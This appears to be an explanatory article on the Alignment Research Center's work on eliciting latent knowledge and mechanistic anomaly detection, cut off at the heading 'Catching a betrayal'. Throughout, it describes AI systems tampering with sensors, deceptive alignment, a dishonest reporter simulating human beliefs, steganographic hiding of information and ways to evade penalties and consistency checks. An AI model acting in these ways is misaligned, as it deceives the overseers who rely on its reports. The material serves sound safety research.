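# From eliciting latent knowledge to mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic arguments: how the Alignment Research Center narrowed its target

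## What eliciting latent knowledge asks for

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to truthfully report what it knows when humans cannot check its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave it its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, though they note that other researchers had described similar difficulties over the previous ten years. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research on alignment, or making AI systems act in line with human interests. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, founded it after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

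ARC also used to include ARC Evals, a group that measures what AI models can do autonomously. The group became a separate non-profit in December 2023 and is now called METR. The theoretical work stayed with ARC, which has since taken up narrower problems, such as flagging outputs that arise for an unusual reason. ARC still presents its current research as the most promising approach to the 2021 agenda. That agenda required a great deal, and how far work on the narrower problems could advance it depends on those requirements.

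### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain the problem with a toy example. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond from thieves, using many sensors and moving parts that together can stop even a sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it.

The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that will follow. People look at samples of this predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure then goes through many action sequences to find one whose predicted footage would get a good rating. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, and recognising a safe diamond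 on a screen is much easier than planning its defence.

An action sequence can end with a diamond on the screen because the real diamond is still on its pedestal, because a thief has swapped it for a fake, or because someone has put a picture in front of the camera. Sensor tampering means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good, and the search procedure does not penalise it. A search powerful enough to find clever defences can also find clever tampering, which may well be easier.

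The owner could install more cameras and have them watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to depend on it. Sufficiently complex plans might defeat any set of sensors, and the owner would in effect be in an arms race with the vault's own security system. They also think it is not enough to avoid building systems that choose incomprehensible plans based on their predicted results, because if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to deploy them.

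Their alternative relies on information already in the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with it, its calculations must take the tampering into account somewhere, since otherwise it could not have got the footage right once the camera stopped showing the room. This information is "latent" because it shapes the forecast without appearing in it. One honest answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan, even without knowing how the theft worked.

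### Two reporters with the same score

To get such answers, researchers add a reporter, which learns to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. The predictor first infers what is happening and then generates video from that. The reporter branches off between these two steps so that it can use everything the predictor has inferred.

Good training data for the reporter is hard to get because humans have to supply the correct answers, and they can do so reliably only where they understand what happened. The obvious plan is therefore to start with a weak AI running the vault. Humans can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering, and can label those cases with confidence. They then train the reporter on these cases and hope it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since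 the predictor already understands the situation and putting that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer.

To show how the plan could go wrong, they suppose that the predictor works as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Given the values that have been seen, one can use the net to calculate how probable the unseen values are. The human has a Bayes net too, but with different variables. The predictor might have one variable for every point (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

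One reporter that training could produce is the direct translator, which answers according to what the predictor knows. It goes through the predictor's points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's categories that position falls under. Training could also produce the human simulator, which answers what a human who saw the same observations would believe. It takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and then reasons as the human would. The two differ only when appearances deceive:

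| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stopped the thief | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief took the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief took the diamond and hid the theft from the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training set contains cases like those in the first two rows, because those are the only cases where humans can vouch for the label. The two reporters give the same answers on these cases, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters step by step to lower the loss, so the data don't determine which reporter it produces. That depends on other factors, such as which reporter is simpler or quicker to compute.

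Labelling mistakes make the problem worse, because when a human confidently mislabels a case, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels. They reason that a method that favoured honesty on perfect data would also tolerate a small error rate. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm.

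This argument proves only that training on easy questions could produce the human simulator, but that possibility is enough for ARC to reject the plan.

### The worst-case standard

ARC holds its methods to a worst-case standard. A method fails this standard if someone can describe a single plausible situation in which it wouldn't work, even if that situation is unlikely.

The research proceeds as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker answers with a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the humans arrive at their labels. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then contest the scenario, for instance by asking for more detail until it turns out to be inconsistent. If the objection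 holds, the breaker needs another case. Otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. The argument about the vault was one round, in which the builder proposed training on easy questions and the breaker won with the two Bayes nets and the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues hope to find a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments. The game could also end with a test case that defeats every strategy and casts doubt on whether ELK is possible.

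To win, the breaker needs a case where the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that it knows is that it correctly predicts an event's visible consequences while denying that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", but among other things they look for a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and thereby lowers the model's loss. This is enough to reject methods when the failures are as blatant as the stolen diamond, but it would be a weaker basis for concluding that a method works. They accept that people will have to make the final judgement until someone solves the problem.

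Real neural networks are not tidy Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a real network probably does something similar some of the time, along with much else, and that it would be odd for a method to handle the full complexity and fail on the simple case. This seems a good reason to use simple cases as tests, but it doesn't tell us how often a method that fails the test would also fail on the networks people actually train. The Alignment Research Center concedes this when it says its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A method that loses the game therefore lacks a guarantee, but it may still work in practice.

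ARC accepts this drawback because it thinks a method that relies on humans understanding an AI system's plans may work well up to roughly human level and fail soon afterwards. There might be little warning and, if progress is fast, little time to find a replacement. ARC therefore wants a method that keeps working however large the models become and whatever they learn. The worst-case approach also lets researchers reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to implement one. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

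### The price of honesty

ARC also requires that a solution not make AI systems much slower or more expensive. Its formal statement of the problem starts with an "unaligned benchmark", a model M trained in the ordinary way to achieve a low loss L(M), with no attention to honesty. A solution to ELK must supply a modified model M⁺ that does the same job and can also answer a question Q in natural language. Training M⁺ must take only a little more computation than training M. M⁺ must also run in similar time and, when not asked a question, reach a similar loss, so that L(M⁺) ≈ L(M). When asked a question, M⁺ must never give an answer A if it unambiguously knows that another answer A′ is better.

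The limit on cost exists because developers compete. If honesty made a system much less capable or more expensive, some developers would skip it, and the most capable systems in use would be ones that nobody could rely on to answer questions honestly.

ARC also hoped that work on ELK would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it will pursue later. Good behaviour in training is then no evidence of good behaviour afterwards, since an honest model and a deceptive one can look the same until the deceptive one has a chance to pursue its goal. Christiano and colleagues expected similar techniques to apply to this problem and to that of the two reporters, because in both cases something must make training favour the honest model over another with the same loss.

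### What a full solution would have given

ARC limited its target to what it called "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that the human already understands and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. The reporter need not teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. Suppose someone replaces a chair, piece by piece, with an exact copy. Whether it is still the same chair is debatable, so ARC accepts either answer. But a solution must prevent the reporter from saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, since that is plainly false.

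Readers asked about this in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work. Cotra explained that a robber might use technology far beyond human understanding. The reporter would not have to explain the technology, but it would still have to report that the diamond was gone. Xu added that ARC wanted correct answers about the diamond "no matter how alien the world gets". Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that this was safe to assume. He argued that what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how humans model the world, and that a powerful search may select exactly the cases where the human concept no longer clearly applies. ARC's answer is to focus on blatant failures as long as every known method still produces them. This is a reasonable way to work, but it doesn't resolve Steiner's worry for any method that avoids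 those failures.

Even within these limits, a full solution would have brought four benefits.

1. Truthful answers. The system would say what it knows, including where a human looking at the same evidence would believe the opposite. It could still be wrong where the predictor itself is mistaken.

2. Answers to many kinds of question. Tampering with a camera is only the example. One could also ask whether the people in a predicted scene are real, whether they are alive, or whether they have had enough to eat. ARC's larger plan needs this breadth, because in that plan people would choose between possible futures by asking about ordinary facts of this sort and would leave the harder questions of value to their later selves.

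3. Answers that hold up in unfamiliar situations. The reporter would stay honest about plans and technologies unlike anything in its training data, where no human could have supplied a label.

4. All this at modest extra cost. Training and running the honest system would take only slightly more computation than the ordinary one, and it would do its original job about as well.

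## The counterexamples to direct solutions

Training on easy questions fails because the human simulator scores as well as the direct translator. The builder can then look for training data on which the two reporters give different answers, or add a penalty that is larger for the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of each approach and found a counterexample to every version.

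### Better training data

People can label more cases correctly if they caused the events themselves. The builder therefore has a trusted human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then record what really happened. If the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates this observer then gives wrong answers in training, and the direct translator does better.

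The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred, doing the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net. In training, this reporter errs only when the predictor itself missed the operator's trick. The direct translator errs in those cases too, so the data no longer favour it over the imitator. But a superhuman system might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The human's Bayes net doesn't include that attack, so even with the best inference the reporter says that the diamond is safe.

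The next strategy is to teach the humans new ideas. Debate and iterated amplification are proposals for training AI assistants on tasks that people can break into pieces small enough to check. Such assistants could do science on the humans' behalf and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works as intended. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that humans can follow. For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation than training a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed to use only slightly more computation than the ordinary system, so the assistants could reach that limit before they have taught the humans all of the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that simulates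 these better-educated humans would pass every test in training but miss any tampering that relies on knowledge the humans still lack.

Imitative generalization, the third strategy, uses gradient descent to search for the change to the human's Bayes net that lets humans predict the footage best. The humans adopt the improved net and use it to label the data. This helps only if the new net still has variables that represent things like the diamond and the robber. The net that predicts best might have no such variables, or might keep their names but change what they stand for. The humans could then predict the footage very well but couldn't learn from the net whether the diamond is in the room.

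This last case is an ontology mismatch, where the predictor's concepts do not match human ones. A predictor might track atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast a society using principles that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which much of the predictor's internal computation corresponds to nothing a human would recognise as a concept. They still see some hope, because if aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might recognise ourselves in it much faster than we could have discovered its laws. But they want a procedure that would let people recognise the right correspondence in any net, and they don't have one, so the builder still faces the original problem.

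Each of these strategies replaces the human judge with a better-informed one, but a reporter can simulate the new judge too. When the predictor knows a fact that the best available judge does not, the labels cannot favour an honest reporter over one that simulates the judge. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center said it suspected that better data alone could not solve ELK, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's internal structure.

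### Penalties on the reporter

A penalty of this kind turns the training objective for a reporter r into

L(r) + λR(r),

where L is the error on the labelled questions, R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. With perfect labels, L is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator, so training favours whichever has the smaller R. The builder needs a penalty that is smaller for the direct translator in every plausible case.

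Penalizing complexity is a natural way to favor the direct translator over the human simulator, but it can fail. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But those definitions can grow with the predictor, and the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a definition of "person" has to go through atoms, molecules and solid bodies, and could end up longer than the entire human model.

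Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans see only total counts of live cells over large areas and think in terms of objects, such as a small pattern that moves diagonally. To find an object, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the object. The human simulator stores only how objects behave, so its length grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is the simpler program.

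Penalising computing time gives the direct translator a better chance. To answer even one question, the human simulator must do inference across the human's net, whereas the direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. Looking up an answer in a predictor with 10¹³ variables may still be slow, but the time saved by reuse could grow with the predictor. The breaker therefore has to assume that the training questions require only fairly easy inference in the human's model. Very hard questions exist, such as what an encrypted message says, but both reporters could be equally unable to answer them. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones, and they leave open the possibility that someone could devise questions that are fastest to answer honestly.

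A related penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things, with the predicted footage coming last, or furthest "downstream". The human simulator needs the footage, whereas the direct translator can stop once the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that went into the variables it reads. If a thief hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the direct translator can report the theft at once, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show.

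The breaker's counterexample to this is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if no one can ever notice. Just after the tampering, the predictor has not yet determined whether he will take the diamond, but it is already clear that the human won't believe he did. A reporter trained to answer quickly can stop as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or the human will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, training may produce a reporter that uses it, and that reporter will answer that the diamond is safe even if the robber has stolen it.

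The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which gives gibberish with a predictor where those variables mean something else. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. But it can escape the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor, checking for a match and answering nonsense if there is none. This description is short if the predictor has a simple structure. A simulation of physics, for example, might have a huge number of variables that all follow the same few laws.

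Comparing answers across many inputs may reveal patterns that no single answer shows. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber trying to take the diamond from a vault that has a 1 per cent chance of stopping him. Some actions have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that X leads to camera tampering 49 per cent of the time, but humans, who can see X, would guess 1 per cent. When X is present, the diamond therefore appears safe about half the time. The human simulator cannot tell why, so it reports tampering in 25 per cent of cases and a successful defence in another 25 per cent, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, with no correlation between them. The builder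 can therefore penalise the odd negative correlation in the human simulator's reports.

A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to remove correlations that would seem suspicious to a human. To know how to adjust them, it must find out where the human's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the predictor on many inputs. But a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to find the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times the size of the human's model, running this smaller model many times would still take very little computation by comparison. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might yet give honesty a large advantage.

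Most of these counterexamples rely on the same imbalance. The resources needed to simulate a human depend on the human's model, which stays fixed, while those needed for honest translation grow with the predictor, which the breaker can make as large as necessary. The breaker's standard reply to any proposed loss is to describe a model that chooses its answers to minimise exactly that loss. The builder must then show either that training would not produce such a model or that the method works anyway.

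### The 2022 prize

ARC invited the public to play the builder, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A strategy could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every difficulty ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new assumption to defeat it. ARC listed nine such difficulties, including the unlimited gap in size between the two models and the possibility that a huge predictor has a short description.

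Two items on the list are counterexamples to hopes discussed in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One hope was that some further sensor or experiment would reveal the tampering. But the camera and controls could already be connected to a simulation so convincing that nothing anyone does afterwards reveals a problem. The other hope was that hidden tampering would resemble tampering that people can see, but it might not do so in any way a human could understand.

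ARC received 197 proposals and, according to its *ELK prize results*, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 reserved for an idea that ARC had not considered and that was either especially promising or hard to break. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered. This suggests that ARC had not overlooked many simple ideas, though the entrants all started from the same report and so may have been drawn to similar ideas.

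The results sort about 90 per cent of the submissions into families and give a counterexample to each. One family rewards a reporter for giving answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes. The builder's reasoning is that if a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the footage is the same as if the diamond were safe, and only the direct translator's answer changes.

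The breaker's reporter uses the footage to calculate how likely a human would consider each possible explanation. It then picks one of these explanations using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that a program uses to generate random choices. Suppose a human would think it equally likely that the diamond is there or gone. The reporter answers yes for about half of the internal states and no for the rest, which is as unpredictable as a yes-or-no answer can be. Each answer fits the footage but is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. In training, where the human is confident, almost every random choice gives the human's answer, so the reporter still matches the labels.

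A reporter that simulates a human and picks an explanation at random is only slightly more complex or slower than the human simulator, so it is also much simpler and faster than the direct translator wherever the human simulator is. It will still do well if the builder measures variation differently, because variation does not show whether the answers depend on the diamond. ARC needed no new assumption to break these proposals, so the best of them received honourable mentions.

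Proposals to make the reporter useful to a second AI did better. The builder gives the reporter's answers to another model and rewards the reporter if the answers help that model with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. Randomly chosen answers should be hard for a model with limited computing power to use. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words (steganography). Builders responded by restricting the answers to a few options and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker must then assume that the reporter can efficiently encode its message in details that the footage leaves open, such as events on the dark side of the moon, or even whether tampering took place. ARC considered this a substantial new assumption and awarded prizes for these proposals.

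Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In one example, each thief in a series raises a fake screen in front of the camera faster than the last, until the tenth raises it between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond. The builder can penalise such jumps if similar situations produce similar internal states. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" completely changes the meaning with little change to the state, so the direct translator's answers would jump as well.

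Another family penalises reporters that would be useful for predicting human behaviour, since the human simulator contains a model of it. Here the breaker scrambles the human simulator's program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can easily adapt it to another task. The other families failed as follows:

| Strategy | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Penalise the reporter for reading many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts may be enough to work out what a human will believe than to work out what is true |
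| Compress the predictor's state so that the footage cannot be recovered from it | The compressor simulates the human and stores only the resulting beliefs |
| Alter the predictor's state so that one answer changes, then check whether the other answers are plausible | The reporter reads the alteration as a coded instruction and simulates a human imagining that change |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adds a wholly new way of predicting, for which simulating humans is simpler than translating |
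| Have the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning | The reporter describes a fictional world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |
| Train on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators | The reporter simulates an evaluator slightly better than the last one, who still misses some tampering |
| Train in simulations where the truth is known | The reporter is honest in the simulations but not in the real world |
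| Hide parts of the input at random | The human simulator allows for its uncertainty about the missing parts |
| Reward answers that help a human predict the footage | The human simulator already has the predicted footage and can fit its answers to it |
| Train several reporters and select those that agree | The human simulators agree with one another |

### What the failures establish

None of the strategies known to ARC worked in the worst case, but this does not prove that every strategy fails. Nobody has shown that one real predictor could have all nine listed features, and ARC invited entrants to argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted one another. Some of the counterexamples are also uncertain. For instance, ARC says that the calculation needed to defeat the compression strategy may not be feasible.

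An impossibility result would need one case that defeats every strategy for the same underlying reason. Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favors the direct translator. By the end of their report, they had several penalties that did this in the simplest version of the counterexample, and they no longer knew whether there was a fundamental difficulty. They thought that if there was one, nobody had yet found a case that captured it cleanly.

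ARC would still use many of these strategies in practice, despite their counterexamples. If it had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan for which at least one of them reported tampering. A reporter that describes a theft no human would have noticed is probably not simulating a human. This approach works only if at least one reporter reveals the problem, and it fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing with each other.

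### Reasons for consistency

Christiano and colleagues were most excited by an approach that looks at why a reporter's answers are consistent, since both reporters can give consistent answers but for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor has some internal structure that keeps diamonds in place, and the translator exposes it. The human simulator's do because it searches for explanations of the footage that a human would find coherent. If researchers could trace why the answers are consistent, they could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers look equally good.

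ARC thinks of a reason, roughly, as a way to verify that a pattern probably holds. The crudest way is to run the whole model on many inputs and check whether the pattern holds. A better way might be to identify a neuron that represents "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another that represents "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a large weight connecting them. Training would then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and score both.

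There are several ways to score the reason. Researchers could prefer simple reasons, hoping that the human simulator's consistency takes longer to explain. They could prefer reasons that rest on facts about the predictor over reasons that rest on facts about the reporter. Or they could treat the reason as evidence for a hypothesis H, that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and the reporter matches up their concepts correctly. They would compare two probabilities,

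P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter),

and accept H if this ratio were large enough to outweigh how unlikely H was at the start. A human simulator should do badly on this test. Once researchers can see that it searches for consistent explanations, its consistency is no longer much evidence that it matches the concepts correctly.

This could be hard for a dishonest reporter to defeat. If the reporter appears consistent in some clever new way, the reason will often be that it calculates what the training process expects, and researchers would be looking for that reason. But in 2021 Christiano and colleagues had no good account of what a reason is or how to use one, and they admitted that the idea was vague.

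*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, states that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted its focus almost entirely to this approach over the previous year. The plan had also changed. ARC had previously planned to judge reporters by the reasons for their consistency. It now planned to find the normal reason why the predictor expects to see a diamond, and to flag any new case where the reason is different. ARC saw two core difficulties, defining an explanation for a complex model's behaviour and finding such explanations automatically. It thought that a failure to find them might be a problem for ELK in general, not only for this approach.

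## Flagging outputs that arise for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input when a model's output arises for different reasons than the same output does on trusted data. In the vault example, the output is a forecast that the diamond will appear on camera, and the trusted data are situations where it appeared because it really was in the vault. Christiano developed the idea with Xu and wrote the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on it.

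### The normal reason for a forecast

A forecast of a safe diamond is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels. The views from different cameras have to match, and the diamond has to look the same from one moment to the next. Random pixels would almost never do this, so there must be some explanation. One explanation is that training made the model match reality, and in reality diamonds stay where they are. Christiano calls this explanation teleological. MAD needs a mechanistic explanation, which shows how the model's weights (the numbers set by training) turn these inputs into this pattern. It can leave out the training process because once the weights are fixed, they determine everything the model does.

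Different predictors will have different mechanistic explanations. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties persist. One that simulates physics might forecast a steady picture because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, this predictor still forecasts a steady picture, but the arrangement of atoms is no longer the same. The picture stays the same because the robber made a fake that reflects light in the same way.

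Even if the copy were perfect down to the last atom, the original explanation for what the camera shows would no longer hold. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them. The robber instead caused an enormous disturbance, designed to leave everything looking the same. Christiano thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have a diamond appear on camera for the normal reason.

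The general problem starts with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output and gives a number. For the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for input x, and 0 if it doesn't. On a trusted data set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the question is how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones. If the predictor forecasts a diamond for 80 per cent of the trusted inputs and also for x*, the difference is 0.2. The normal reasons account for all of it if the forecast depends on the diamond staying in place, and for none of it if the forecast depends on a picture in front of the camera. To turn this into a calculation, one needs a formal notion of explanation, which ARC was still trying to develop.

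### Outliers, interpretability and ELK

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things with unusual measurements. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Xu gave the example of a factory that doesn't know what a bad widget looks like but knows that the average widget is good. The factory can hold back any widget that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. MAD also uses the normal case as its standard, but it compares the reasoning that led to an output, because a model that has tampered with the sensors can make every measurement look fine.

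A model can process a strange input in the normal way. In Xu's example, a model that has learned to add receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If it adds them with the same algorithm, the output should not be flagged. A model can also process an ordinary input abnormally. *MAD Agenda*, an undated research note, describes a model that does something terrible whenever it rolls a 1 on a billion-sided die, which could not be detected from the input alone.

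The same note compares MAD with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe can learn to tell two reasons apart if it has labelled examples of both. But the trusted data contain no examples of the bad reason, so a probe trained on them might still report the good reason when the bad one produced the output.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to understand a network's internal computations, usually in terms that people can follow. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that nobody can fully reverse-engineer a large model, and that MAD doesn't require it. MAD only has to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and researchers can then examine that case with interpretability tools. In the paper's version of the problem, a defender has a trained model and some trusted examples on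 which it behaves normally, but doesn't know how the model was trained and doesn't need to know which part of the network represents a diamond.

MAD also requires much less than ELK. An honest reporter could answer many kinds of question, whereas an anomaly detector only flags when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason. The owner wouldn't learn the reason, but could still reject the plan.

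### The algorithm

Christiano first considers a simple case in which the behaviour can arise for N separate reasons, and only one of them operates at a time. Reason k produces the behaviour with probability p_k on the trusted data. Some of these reasons may be bad, because even carefully prepared data might include a little tampering. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they assume that the bad ones are rare. The algorithm has four steps:

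1. Find an explanation for the behaviour on the trusted data, and divide it into reasons.

2. Choose a number ε that is larger than the share of the behaviour due to bad reasons.

3. Call a set of reasons S "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, so that the sum of p_k over S is at least (1 − ε)(p_1 + … + p_N).

4. When a new input produces the behaviour, work out how much of it each plausibly good set explains. The smallest of these fractions is the input's score, and a low score raises a flag.

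The last step uses the smallest fraction because the researchers don't know which set is right. The set of all the good reasons must be plausibly good, since the bad reasons make up less than ε, so the score can't exceed the fraction that the good reasons explain. If the diamond appears only because of tampering, that fraction is zero, and so is the score. A reason that never operated on the trusted data also gets a score of zero, because it isn't in any of the sets. In this simple case the algorithm catches all tampering, as long as ε is large enough and the explanation keeps tampering separate from the good reasons.

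For example, suppose the diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it (A), because the vault stopped a thief (B), or because a thief tampered with the camera (C). Their shares of the behaviour on the trusted data are 0.90, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The owner sets ε at 0.001, so a plausibly good set has to account for at least 0.999:

| Set of reasons | Share of the behaviour | Plausibly good? |
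|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.9999 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.9001 | No |
| B and C | 0.1 | No |

No single reason reaches 0.999 either, so only the first two sets count. If a new input shows a diamond because of C, the set of A and B explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the algorithm flags the input. If the diamond appears because of B, both sets explain it fully, so the score is 1 and the input passes. The algorithm detects the tampering without any label marking C as the bad reason.

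### False alarms from many small reasons

Now suppose that B is really 1,000 different, equally common defences, each accounting for 0.0000999 of the behaviour. A set that leaves out one of them still accounts for 0.9999001 of the behaviour, so it is plausibly good. But this set doesn't explain the behaviour when the omitted defence stops a thief, so the algorithm wrongly flags the input. The same is true for each of the other 999 defences. Together, the 1,000 defences account for 0.0999 of the behaviour, so the algorithm would raise a false alarm in almost one in ten of the cases where the diamond appears safe in the trusted data.

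This happens because the algorithm uses only how common a reason is to decide whether to flag it. When the reasons are separate, it flags every reason whose share is ε or less. In Christiano's more extreme example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond's stable appearance comes from a billion equally important kinds of object permanence. Each kind's share is then ε, the maximum allowed for tampering, so the algorithm flags every input.

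One remedy is to make ε smaller, but this wouldn't be enough in the vault example because each defence is slightly rarer than tampering. Any ε small enough to let the defences pass would let tampering pass too. The owner would first have to reduce the share of tampering in the trusted data. If it fell to 0.00001, an ε of 0.00005 would let the defences pass and still flag tampering.

Christiano's other remedy is to have the AI propose a range of plans in which the different reasons occur about as often as they normally do. A group of reasons that accounts for 0.1% of the trusted behaviour should then account for about 0.1% of the plans, and a much larger share would be suspicious.

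Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. How common they are will depend on how finely the explanation divides the behaviour, and he does not estimate this for a real network. An explanation that treated all 1,000 defences as one reason would avoid the false alarms, but if it also counted tampering under that reason, it would miss the theft.

Xu told Filan that more data could keep false alarms rare, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted examples, any mechanism that occurs much more often than once in a million inputs would probably have appeared. If the detector flags every mechanism that doesn't appear in the trusted examples, Xu expects a false-alarm rate of around one in a million. People could check each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to the trusted list.

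This works for any single mechanism, but the rates add up across mechanisms. A million examples can cover at most a million of Christiano's billion kinds of object permanence, or 0.1 per cent of them, so the detector would flag at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary new inputs. More data would help, but the amount needed grows with the number of mechanisms.

### Which sets to allow

The reasons in a real network won't be neatly separate, so the Alignment Research Center's general version of the algorithm uses "sub-explanations" instead of sets. A sub-explanation keeps some of the full explanation's mechanisms and ignores the rest. It is plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data.

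Xu describes a vault with two sensors that sometimes malfunction separately but rarely together. A sub-explanation can assume that they never malfunction together, which might reduce its ability to explain the trusted data by only one part in a thousand. But if a thief makes both sensors report a diamond, the sub-explanation can't explain why they agree. The algorithm looks for mechanisms that can be ignored with almost no effect on explaining the trusted data but a large effect on explaining the new input.

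The algorithm can't allow every possible sub-explanation. If any list of individual cases counted as one, then every input would have a list containing "every case except this one". That list would cover almost all the trusted data but explain nothing about the omitted case, so the algorithm would flag every input. ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like choosing terms from a sum, where a term such as B covers many cases and leaving it out means giving up all of them.

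Allowing too few sets also causes problems. If the owner could only keep or drop B and C together, the only plausibly good set would be all of A, B and C. That set explains C, so the tampering would not be flagged. The allowed sets have to be fine enough to separate tampering from good reasons, but not so fine that they can single out any case. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among several unsolved problems, any of which could make the approach fail.

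### Catching a betrayal

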